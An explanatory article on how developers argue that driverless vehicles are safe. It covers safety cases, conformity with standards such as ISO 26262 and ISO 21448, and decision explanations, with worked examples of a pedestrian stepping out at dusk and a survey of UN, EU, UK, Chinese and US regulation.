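# Arguing that driverless vehicles are safe: conformity with standards and explanation of behaviour

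## What a safety case is and the two ways of arguing it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Nuclear operators, offshore oil companies and railways have written safety cases for decades. Companies that want to run driverless vehicles now write them too, and regulators have begun to demand them. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for driverless systems, which centres on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

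"Acceptably safe" usually means free of unreasonable risk, which is risk that society's standards would not tolerate. Nobody can show that a car will never hit anyone, so the developer has to show that the remaining risk is low enough. In a conformity argument, the developer reasons that the system is safe because it, or the process that produced it, meets a standard. The developer can also argue from behaviour, using decision explanations, which are accounts of why the system took particular driving actions. Measured performance, such as a crash rate over millions of miles, is a check on both kinds of argument.

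### The system and the roads it drives on

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for as long as the system is engaged. The task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination or deciding when to travel.

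SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and only Levels 3, 4 and 5 count as an ADS. At Levels 1 and 2, a human drives with help from the system and has to supervise it. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request or when something obviously fails. A Level 4 system needs no such person, because it can bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself if a sensor fails or the weather gets too bad. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition. A Level 5 system can do the same on any road a human could drive.

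Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco are Level 4. Most of the argument about driverless vehicles concerns that level, because nobody on board is there to catch a mistake. Staff in a remote centre may still advise a stuck vehicle, for instance by identifying an object in its lane as an empty bag. SAE International classes this as remote assistance, and the ADS continues to drive. The levels define who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it, so a Level 4 classification is not evidence of safety.

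Levels 3 and 4 have an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic conditions for which designers built the system. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The safety claim applies only within the ODD. A developer can make the claim easier to defend by shrinking the ODD, but this makes the vehicle less useful. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) illustrates this trade-off with a delivery robot restricted to a few downtown streets in fair weather.

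### Claims, arguments and evidence

Safety cases grew out of disasters. The best known are the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The industries involved already had safety standards, but the York computer scientist Tim Kelly points out in *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) that these often rested on prescriptive codes, or lists of things to do. His earlier paper, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), describes how European regulators then shifted the burden to developers and operators, who had to argue that their systems were safe instead of showing that they had obeyed the code. Kelly's research at York in the 1990s gave the argument its modern form, alongside work by Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard.

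In that form, a safety case has three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that could be true or false. Evidence is factual material such as test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and is the part people most often leave out. "The vehicle is safe" is too vague for any single test to support or refute, so the author breaks it into narrower and narrower claims until a piece of evidence can directly support or refute each one.

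Many authors draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at York in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) now defines it. Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning step between a goal and the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to evidence. Other shapes hold context and assumptions. The arrows may never form a loop, so no claim can support itself.

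Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, drew a fragment about pedestrians that shows how this works. In words, it runs as follows:

- Goal: the ADS is safe with respect to pedestrians.
- Goal beneath it: the average time between collisions with pedestrians is long enough.
- Strategy: set a required time for each band of impact speed, and argue band by band.
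- Goals beneath the strategy, one per band: collisions below 10 km/h happen at most once in 100,000 hours of driving, for example, and those above 40 km/h at most once in a billion hours.
- Goals beneath each of those, one per type of road: when a pedestrian appears in the road, the probability of such a collision stays below a limit.

The limit in the last step is the average time between encounters with a pedestrian divided by the required time between collisions. For an urban road at 50 km/h, about 30 mph, Krook and colleagues assume one encounter in every 1,000 hours. The ADS may then have a collision above 40 km/h in no more than 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 of those encounters, or one in a million. For a collision below 10 km/h, the limit is one in a hundred. The evidence goes under these goals. Earlier researchers had used simulations of the braking system as evidence, and Krook and colleagues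 propose a mathematical proof about a model of the vehicle.

Laying out the argument this way lets a sceptical reader find the weak step quickly. Here, the rate of one encounter per 1,000 hours is an assumption. If pedestrians on these streets step out once every 100 hours, the one-in-a-million limit becomes one in ten million, and evidence that was good enough before no longer is. SCSC itself warns that a tidy diagram does not make its contents true.

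### Evidence about the process and evidence about the product

Process evidence concerns how people developed and managed the system, and includes audits, design reviews, hazard analyses and training records. Product evidence concerns the system itself, and includes test results, road data and analysis of its decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* classifies the process followed and the competence of staff as indirect evidence. Such evidence is indirect because inferring "the vehicle brakes in time" from "the team worked carefully" requires a further premise, that teams working in this way tend to build vehicles that brake in time.

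For a long time, engineers in several industries took that premise for granted. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs* describes a tradition of treating compliance with accepted practice as adequate safety; its subject is off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear plants. In *On Software Certification*, Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford criticise this habit by comparing software with a baby walker. An inspector certifies a walker by performing precisely defined tests on it and measuring the outcome, whereas software certifiers mostly examine how the developers worked. Wassyng and colleagues argue that reliable software requires domain-specific tests of the product.

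The baby walker also shows that conformity and process are different. A standard can prescribe a test of the product, and a developer whose product passes has both conformed to the standard and produced evidence about the product itself. In practice, conformity arguments for complex software rely heavily on process, because no set of tests covers everything the software might do, and careful development is supposed to prevent failures in untested situations. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, finds it sensible to combine compliance with an explicit argument, and notes that experts disagree even on what the software standards should contain.

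It is harder to show that following standards makes a vehicle safe when the vehicle uses machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* that developers could not rely on standards for learned components, because too few validated standards existed. Standards bodies have since published several documents written for automated driving, but a developer who follows them still has to give a reason to think that doing so produces a safe vehicle.

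### Three things called explanation

A regulator who asks a company to explain its vehicle may get any of three answers. The company can hand over its safety case, which sets out why the whole system is acceptably safe, or its development documentation, which records how engineers built and checked the system. It can also explain a single decision, such as why the car braked at a certain corner.

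A safety case is most easily confused with the documentation, because the same documents appear in both. Diemert and Weber describe industries where engineers follow an established process and accumulate test results, analyses and inspection reports, but don't write down their reasoning about why these matter for the particular system. Some authors call this an "implicit safety case", a term Diemert and Weber use while conceding that it contradicts itself, since a safety case has to be written. An assessor can dispute a step in an explicit case, but with only the reports must first reconstruct the argument, and may produce a better one than the company ever had.

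A decision explanation has a much narrower scope. If the company can correctly explain a thousand well-judged stops, the explanations help show how the system works and may expose a bad habit, such as braking for shadows. They do not establish how often the system will fail to stop, because the thousand cases may include none of the hard ones. Explanations also vary in faithfulness, the degree to which they report what really produced the decision. Some driving models write out a reason in words as they act, but a fluent reason may not be what caused the action. A brake-test report does not have this problem, though it can be wrong in other ways.

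### Why the driving is hard to predict

An ODD limits the roads and the weather but does not list the situations that can arise within them, and Krook and colleagues describe the set of possible behaviours as typically infinite. The vehicle also changes its own surroundings. If it slows, a cyclist may move into the gap, and its next decision then has to take the cyclist into account. A mistake can also go unnoticed. If an ADS decides to pass a pedestrian who stands too close to the road, it gives up the option of braking in time, but the mistake becomes visible only if the pedestrian steps out. The streets themselves can change too, and Diemert and Weber imagine a city that paints some of its kerbs red with little warning, so that a robot trained on grey kerbs no longer finds the edge of the pavement.

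An engineer can check the code of a conventional brake controller against a written requirement, but no one has a complete written requirement for "recognise a pedestrian" in terms of the numbers a camera delivers, so developers train a neural network on examples instead. Bloomfield and colleagues called for new safety specifications for learned components. They thought some vision algorithms might be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for safety, but were more hopeful about the components that plan the vehicle's path.

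A trained network can also be sensitive to very small changes in its input. It may recognise a person in one camera frame and miss the same person in the next because of pixel changes too slight for a human to notice. Researchers have tried to prove pointwise robustness, which means that no change below a certain size to one given input alters the network's output. Bloomfield and colleagues judged that pointwise robustness provides no evidence for the robustness of the whole system. A proof about one image does not cover the other images the camera will deliver, and glare or rain changes an image by far more than such proofs usually allow.

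Finally, the software changes. A company can send a new version to its whole fleet overnight, and miles driven on the old version support claims about the new one only as far as the two behave alike. Engineers traditionally wrote a safety case once, before deployment. Bloomfield and colleagues want the case to also show that the vehicle will remain trustworthy as its software, its environment and the threats to it change.

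Designers can reduce the dependence on unpredictable parts, for example by adding a safety monitor, a simpler component that checks the learned component and takes over when the vehicle nears an unsafe state. This works only if the designers can describe a region of behaviour that is safe, still useful, and easier to verify than the learned component. They can often do this for braking distances, but it is much less clear what simpler component could recognise that a shape behind a van is a child. An ADS may still have a steady overall failure rate even if nobody can predict its next decision.

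### A pedestrian at dusk

Suppose a Level 4 vehicle is driving at dusk on a dry street with a 30 mph limit. The street and the light are both within the ODD. A pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb and into the vehicle's lane, and the ADS must brake.

Much depends on what the ADS did before the pedestrian was visible. If full braking begins half a second after the pedestrian comes into view, and the vehicle then decelerates at 7 metres per second squared, a reasonable figure for a dry road, it needs about 19.5 metres to stop from 30 mph and about 10 metres from 20 mph. If the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, a vehicle that had already slowed to 20 mph for the van stops in time, but one travelling at the 30 mph limit hits the pedestrian at roughly 18 mph. The decision whether to slow for the van therefore mattered most, and an account of the braking alone would leave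 it out.

A developer making a conformity argument would say that the team followed a recognised standard in identifying the hidden pedestrian in poor light as a hazard, setting requirements for speed and braking, and testing the ADS against them. The developer would add that an independent auditor checked the records, and would conclude that the risk is acceptable on this street and in the rest of the ODD.

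A decision explanation for the same event might read: "The ADS detected a person at the edge of the van, predicted the person would enter the lane, and braked because the two paths crossed. If it had predicted the person would stay at the kerb, it would have kept its speed."

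## What the developer must show, and to whom

Before a developer can argue that its automated driving system (ADS) is safe, it has to specify what it is claiming. Legislators and regulators use three main benchmarks for "acceptably safe". The ADS must be free of unreasonable risk, or drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, or cause fewer harms than human drivers do overall. A system can meet one of these benchmarks and fail another.

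### The three benchmarks in numbers

In a hypothetical city, people drive 100 million miles a year and have 400 crashes that injure someone, or 4 per million miles. Drunk, distracted or speeding drivers account for 20 million of those miles and 240 of those crashes. Everyone else has 160 crashes in 80 million miles, or 2 per million. Two companies want to run driverless vehicles there.

| Driver | Injury crashes per million miles | Of these, crashes with pedestrians |
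|---|---|---|
| All human drivers | 4 | 0.4 |
| Careful human drivers | 2 | 0.2 |
| System A | 3 | 0.3 |
| System B | 1.5 | 0.8 |

System A has 25% fewer injury crashes than human drivers as a whole, so it meets the overall benchmark, but it fails the comparison with careful drivers because it has 50% more than they do. Its effect on injuries in the city also depends on which drivers it replaces. Injuries fall if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but rise if they would otherwise have taken a taxi with a careful driver.

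System B has fewer crashes than even the careful drivers, but it hits pedestrians four times as often as they do. Suppose the only cause is that it does not slow for parked vans at dusk. A regulator could well call that risk unreasonable, since it falls on people who never chose to ride in the vehicle and the company could remove it. System B counts as driving as safely as a competent and careful human if the assessor compares total crashes, but not if the assessor compares each situation separately.

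A crash rate alone cannot settle whether a risk is unreasonable. American statute defines motor vehicle safety partly in terms of unreasonable risk. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) points out that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety agency, decides what is unreasonable mostly when it pursues defects and breaches of its standards.

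The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, considered three benchmarks in a 2022 joint report: the competent and careful driver, the average driver, and a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault. A vehicle could meet the third standard while doing little to avoid accidents caused by other people's mistakes. Some of the people they consulted thought all three standards were too low. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) likewise wants developers to beat the recent accident record for the area and service in question. In a Consumer Reports survey in December 2024, 68% of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones.

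### Measuring a competent and careful driver

The UN rules combine two of the benchmarks. An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

When NHTSA invited comments on the draft in early 2026, Consumer Reports called the comparison with a human driver "foundational as a general concept" but insufficient without objective evaluation criteria. A manufacturer needs such criteria to certify that it complies, and the agency needs them to check the claim if doubts arise later. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, similarly pointed out that the draft defined neither the baseline driver nor how to demonstrate equivalence. It asked for measurable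 criteria tied to particular driving scenarios. For some of the draft's other clauses, the Alliance would prefer a standard of unreasonable risk, which avoids the hypothetical driver but is no easier to measure, as System B shows.

The drafters responded with guidance and did not change the regulation's wording. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the proposal behind that guidance, would have the manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver. The July 2026 version, *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE (the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations), treats this driver as a general, technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers may use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour, or both, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better. François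 Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, has defended the regulation on broader grounds, arguing in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that a common framework gives manufacturers certainty and consumers confidence.

Whether an ADS passes can depend on the choice of approach. An older UN rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, Regulation No. 157, models a competent driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. On the street at dusk, this driver would cover about 15.4 metres at 30 mph before the brakes act, and so would hit a pedestrian who appears 15 metres ahead at full speed. An ADS that was also travelling at 30 mph, but hits the pedestrian at 18 mph, does better than this reference driver. A developer who starts from behaviour would ask what a competent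 driver does when approaching a parked van in poor light. If a competent driver would slow to 20 mph, the same ADS fails because it was travelling at 30 mph.

The guidance makes the benchmark usable, but much of the objection still holds. Each developer proposes its own benchmark and an assessor has to judge it, so two authorities could disagree about the same vehicle. Crash data leave similar room for disagreement. In the invented city, the human rate is 4 or 2 per million miles, depending on which drivers the developer counts. The guidance calls for appropriate selection and interpretation of such data, but people can still dispute what is appropriate. Regulation No. 157 shows that regulators can define a human driver's performance in numbers for at least a few motorway manoeuvres, but nobody has done so for everything that can happen on a city street.

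### Type approval and self-certification

Countries also differ in who judges the argument. The EU, Japan and Britain use type approval, in which a public authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer itself declares that its vehicles meet the federal standards and puts them on sale. NHTSA can test them afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls.

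A safety case fits type approval more easily than self-certification, because under type approval an official reads the case, questions it and can reject it. Self-certification works only if manufacturers can tell for themselves whether they comply, so American law requires the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) to be objective. A manufacturer can test whether a car stops within the prescribed distance, but deciding whether it is "free of unreasonable risk" requires judgement.

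The Alliance for Automotive Innovation concludes that rules about safety management and safety cases go beyond what the FMVSS have traditionally covered. In its view, regulating a company's processes does not set a minimum for the vehicle's performance, and third-party review does not remove the subjectivity. Consumer Reports supports safety cases but fears that under self-certification they would become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless they are independently reviewed. Both positions rest on the fact that a safety case needs someone to assess it, and the American system has no one in place to do so before sale.

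### The United Nations texts

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two regulations with a shared technical foundation. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's approvals, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates, with each country deciding whether and how to write them into its own law.

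The two texts also take effect differently. Under a United Nations (2026) notice issued on 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. It would then enter into force immediately, in late January 2027. The June vote established GTR 26 at the UN, and national rule-making comes next. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country which cannot incorporate the text must give WP.29 its reasons in writing.

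Both texts require a reasoned safety case. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on the safety management system (SMS), the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An SMS consists of the roles, procedures and checks by which a company controls safety throughout a product's life. The manufacturer must run an SMS, describe the ODD, test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and then submit its safety case to the authority. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adds that the authority may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

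The draft did contain performance requirements, in words rather than numbers. One of them, which Sidley quotes, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Read literally, this sets a standard like that of the faultless driver in the British law commissions' report. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the requirement unachievable, because sensors have blind spots, other people behave unpredictably and a vehicle needs distance to stop. Whether an ADS meets it depends on what counts as a "cause". The ADS's driving helped to cause the collision at dusk if it should have slowed for the van; otherwise, the cause was the pedestrian stepping out too late for anyone to stop.

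Some of the detail is still unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, a British paper of September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. WP.29 may adopt the guidance document in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), a few weeks after the regulation is due to take effect. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users". Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), and the negotiators put the question off.

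### China, the European Union and Britain

China has built more specific rules on GTR 26. Its industry ministry announced in June that national standards would add more detailed technical requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 followed on 30 July. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

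China has added fixed requirements to a framework that centres on a safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the human in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the ADS must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must also switch on the hazard lights, and nobody can reactivate the ADS without restarting the vehicle. An assessor can check each of these points on a test track.

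The EU has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) combines performance requirements and tests with documentation from the manufacturer because, according to its preamble, these systems are complex. The documents must demonstrate that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users, so a developer must make a reasoned case as well as pass the tests. The rules also set parameters for the traffic scenarios and criteria for judging the manufacturer's results, especially those from simulation.

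Unlike the UN texts, the 2022 regulation gives an indicative numerical target for bringing an ADS to market, one death per ten million hours of operation, but it leaves the manufacturer to define and justify its own criteria. A vehicle averaging 25 mph would cover 250 million miles in ten million hours. ETSC has warned against deriving such targets from old national averages. It gives the example of automated valet parking, where decades-old figures for whole categories of vehicle are a poor guide to the risk in a car park.

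*EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, from Germany's federal motor transport authority (KBA), lists a certificate for the manufacturer's safety management system among the preconditions for approval. The 2022 EU rules allowed approvals only for small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The Commission amended those rules on 3 March 2026 through *Regulation 2026/481*. According to the online guide *EU ADS Type Approval*, the amendment adds a route for automated valet parking and begins to lift the limit for that use. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its own approval system.

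Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two benchmarks that other jurisdictions use separately. It requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. System A would fail the first aim, but could achieve the second if it mainly replaced bad drivers.

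In addition to type approval, ministers use the principles to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". The Act contains no fixed driving test, so a company has to argue that its vehicle satisfies the principles. The government called for evidence on what the principles should contain in the summer of 2025 and planned to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. It therefore has to address the concern of consultees who insisted to the law commissions that a standard must be measurable.

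### The United States

No federal standard in the United States tests how well an ADS drives. A company must certify that its vehicles conform to the FMVSS, which set fixed tests for equipment such as brakes and windscreen wipers. NHTSA deals with the driving itself mainly after deployment. States add their own rules.

In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and declined to treat it as a rare edge case. Any of the developers could have honestly certified their vehicles against every existing standard, because none of those standards covers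 encounters with ambulances.

NHTSA is now changing the standards, but mostly to remove assumptions about a human driver. Ashraf (2026) reports in *Trump Administration To Ease Safety Mandates For Automated Vehicles* that the transport secretary announced three rulemakings in March. One proposal concerns FMVSS 103 and 104, which deal with clearing the windscreen so that a driver can see. Consumer Reports argues in *CR comments to NHTSA on the notice of proposed rulemaking* that the agency should go on to set specific, objective requirements for what an ADS must perceive. Such requirements would suit self-certification, although an ADS must do more than perceive a pedestrian to avoid hitting one.

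In the United States, safety cases may become part of voluntary federal guidance. On 31 July NHTSA opened a consultation, running until 31 July 2027, on updating that guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, safety management systems and encounters with emergency responders. In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced H.R. 7390, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations, but they expect it to influence what American officials regard as credible evidence.

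### Whether anyone has a right to an explanation

None of these regimes bases approval on explanations of individual driving decisions. NHTSA's outline of the draft GTR lists six groups of provisions: driving, interaction with users, the manufacturer's duties, testing, the safety case and monitoring after deployment. It does not list a duty to explain individual decisions. A developer may include such explanations in its safety case, and the data recorder that the UN texts require can help an investigator reconstruct an event, but the recording alone does not explain why the vehicle acted as it did.

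The UN texts are also technology-neutral, so they apply to an ADS whether or not it uses machine learning. They leave open how an assessor should treat a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect. France raised this problem in the working party in September 2022 and called transparency the basis for trust in AI, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

In October 2026 Japan brought it back for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to driving decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the Japanese paper, Japan was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, that its behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that negotiators first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements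 specific to these systems, and only then amend the rules. The group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

The same month, the Netherlands proposed another approach, which would require manufacturers to run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes. The Dutch paper presents this as a way to avoid AI-specific product tests and re-approval of model updates. Dropping re-approval would be a considerable change, since another UN paper on AI treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. The Dutch plan relies on evidence about the manufacturer's processes, so an assessor who followed it could approve a model without learning why it makes the vehicle brake.

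Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a right to explanation, but it does not cover a vehicle's driving decisions, so a pedestrian hit by a driverless car cannot use it to make the operator explain the braking. The article lets people ask an organisation to explain the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them. It applies to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex III also lists safety components in the management of road traffic, but Article 86 expressly excludes them. Vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, and Article 2 exempts products in that section from most of the Act's provisions.

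The Act affects vehicles indirectly. Article 109 obliges the European Commission to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI when it writes new rules for automated vehicles under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. Those requirements include record-keeping, human oversight, and enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output.

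## Arguing from conformity with technical standards

Regulators who require a safety case mostly let the developer decide its technical content, and developers usually start from published standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has separate standards for different causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults in a vehicle's electronics and software, and ISO 21448 covers harm caused by a vehicle that is working as designed. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to machine learning. The University of York's AMLAS guidance explains how to build a safety case for a single learned component. UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 address the automated vehicle as a whole.

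### ISO 26262: harm caused by faults

ISO 26262 dates from 2011, with a second edition in 2018. Its subject is functional safety, meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, describes the procedure. Engineers first write down what the system should do. They then list the ways it could malfunction, pair each malfunction with a driving situation, and rate the result on three scales:

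- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, according to how often the vehicle is in that situation.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), and concerns an average driver's ability to avoid the harm.

Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. Schildbach's shortcut is to add the three numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower total, or a zero on any scale, means QM ("quality management"), for which ordinary engineering practice is enough.

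Suppose a chip fails while a vehicle is on the street at dusk, and the command to brake never reaches the brakes. In an ordinary car with automatic emergency braking, severity is S3, because a pedestrian hit at 30 mph may die. Exposure is E4 if the car spends most of its time on streets with pedestrians. Controllability might be C2, since the driver is watching the road and can still press the brake pedal. The three numbers add up to 9, so the hazard is ASIL C. In a driverless vehicle nobody can press the pedal, so the controllability rating becomes C3 and the hazard becomes ASIL D.

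These ratings depend on the analyst's judgement. An analyst who defined the situation more narrowly, as a street lined with parked vans at dusk, might lower the exposure rating by one level, to E3, and the driverless vehicle would drop back to ASIL C. The hardware target would then be at most 100 dangerous failures per billion hours, ten times the limit of 10 at ASIL D.

The team next writes a safety goal, such as "the vehicle must not lose the ability to brake", and derives detailed requirements from it. Each requirement inherits the goal's ASIL. Engineers may lower the level of individual parts by using two sufficiently independent channels, either of which can stop the vehicle. Software has no target failure rate because its errors are systematic, meaning that a bug produces the same mistake whenever the same conditions arise. Duplication also helps less with software, since independent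 teams tend to make the same errors. The argument for software therefore rests mostly on evidence about the development process, and a higher ASIL requires a more rigorous process.

### Controllability without a driver

*Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) applies this procedure to a Level 4 vehicle that protects roadworks on motorway hard shoulders without human supervision. But the controllability scale measures a driver's reactions, and this vehicle has no driver. Schildbach deals with this problem by rating controllability C3 in almost every case. Every potentially fatal hazard then receives at least ASIL A unless its exposure is E0, and the controllability scale no longer distinguishes between hazards.

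Fitting an ADS to an existing car creates a less visible problem. The carmaker's engineers will have rated many faults as controllable because they expected a human driver to deal with them. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), a collection of essays by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, lists some of these expectations. The driver is expected to press harder on the pedal when power assistance fails, keep the car straight after a tyre bursts, and steer to a stop in the dark when the headlights go out. The ADS now has to do all of this. If the carmaker does not share its analysis, the ADS developer may have to guess which driver abilities the ratings depended on. The car and the ADS can therefore each conform to ISO 26262 even though the ADS may be unable to handle a fault that the carmaker rated as controllable.

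In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose two measures to supplement the controllability scale. Transferability is the vehicle's ability to hand over from its main driving function to a backup that brings it to a safe state in time. It has four classes, from T0 for a seamless handover to T3 for no usable backup. Predictability is how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's next move before they have to commit to their own. Both measures are proposals for standards bodies to consider and are not part of ISO 26262.

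Its most useful idea is to compare the backup that engineers designed with the one possible on a particular street. Suppose the design qualifies for class T1 because the vehicle can pull over after a fault. On a street where parked vans line the kerb, it can only stop in its lane, and the evidence supports T2. Shinde and colleagues would then have the developer qualify the claim, test further or remove such streets from the ODD. The measure helps only with faults that the vehicle detects early enough. A vehicle travelling at 30 mph reaches a pedestrian 15 metres ahead in about 1.1 seconds, which leaves little time for any handover. Predictable behaviour would not help this pedestrian much either, since someone hidden behind a van may not see the vehicle.

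### Where ISO 26262 stops

A neural network that fails to recognise a pedestrian may have no fault in the ISO 26262 sense if the chips work, the code runs as written, and the network computes what its training led it to compute. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, by Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), describes the methods behind the approval of BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They point out that ISO 26262 assumes the specification is already safe. If nobody specified that the vehicle should slow down for potholes or parked vans, then driving fast over or past them is not a malfunction, and the analysis produces no requirement about it.

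Werling and colleagues see a deeper problem with expecting engineers to fix every error they find. It might be reasonable to require the ADS to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre, but with enough testing, every current perception system will violate this requirement somewhere. Engineers can make the violations rarer but cannot eliminate them, and ISO 26262 has no good way to handle a component with a small, permanent error rate unless the errors are random hardware failures.

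### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

ISO 21448, published in its current form in 2022, addresses these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise from an incomplete specification, inadequate sensor or algorithm performance, or foreseeable misuse. In the standard's terms, a shortfall in specification or performance is a "functional insufficiency", and the circumstance that exposes it is a "triggering condition".

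The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Before launch, the scenarios might fall out like this:

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian uses a well-lit crossing and the vehicle stops | A carrier bag blows past a street lamp and the vehicle correctly ignores it |
| Hazardous | A pedestrian steps out from behind a van while the vehicle is doing 30 mph | A person carries a large mirror across the road and the vehicle does not detect them |

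Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They deal with known hazards by improving the design or restricting the ODD, and then test whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to discover the unknown hazards first. One way is to start from a known weakness, such as a camera's poor performance in low light, and ask which situations in the ODD would expose it. Another is to combine features of the ODD systematically and see where the vehicle performs poorly in simulation or on a track. Driving on real roads can reveal combinations nobody thought of.

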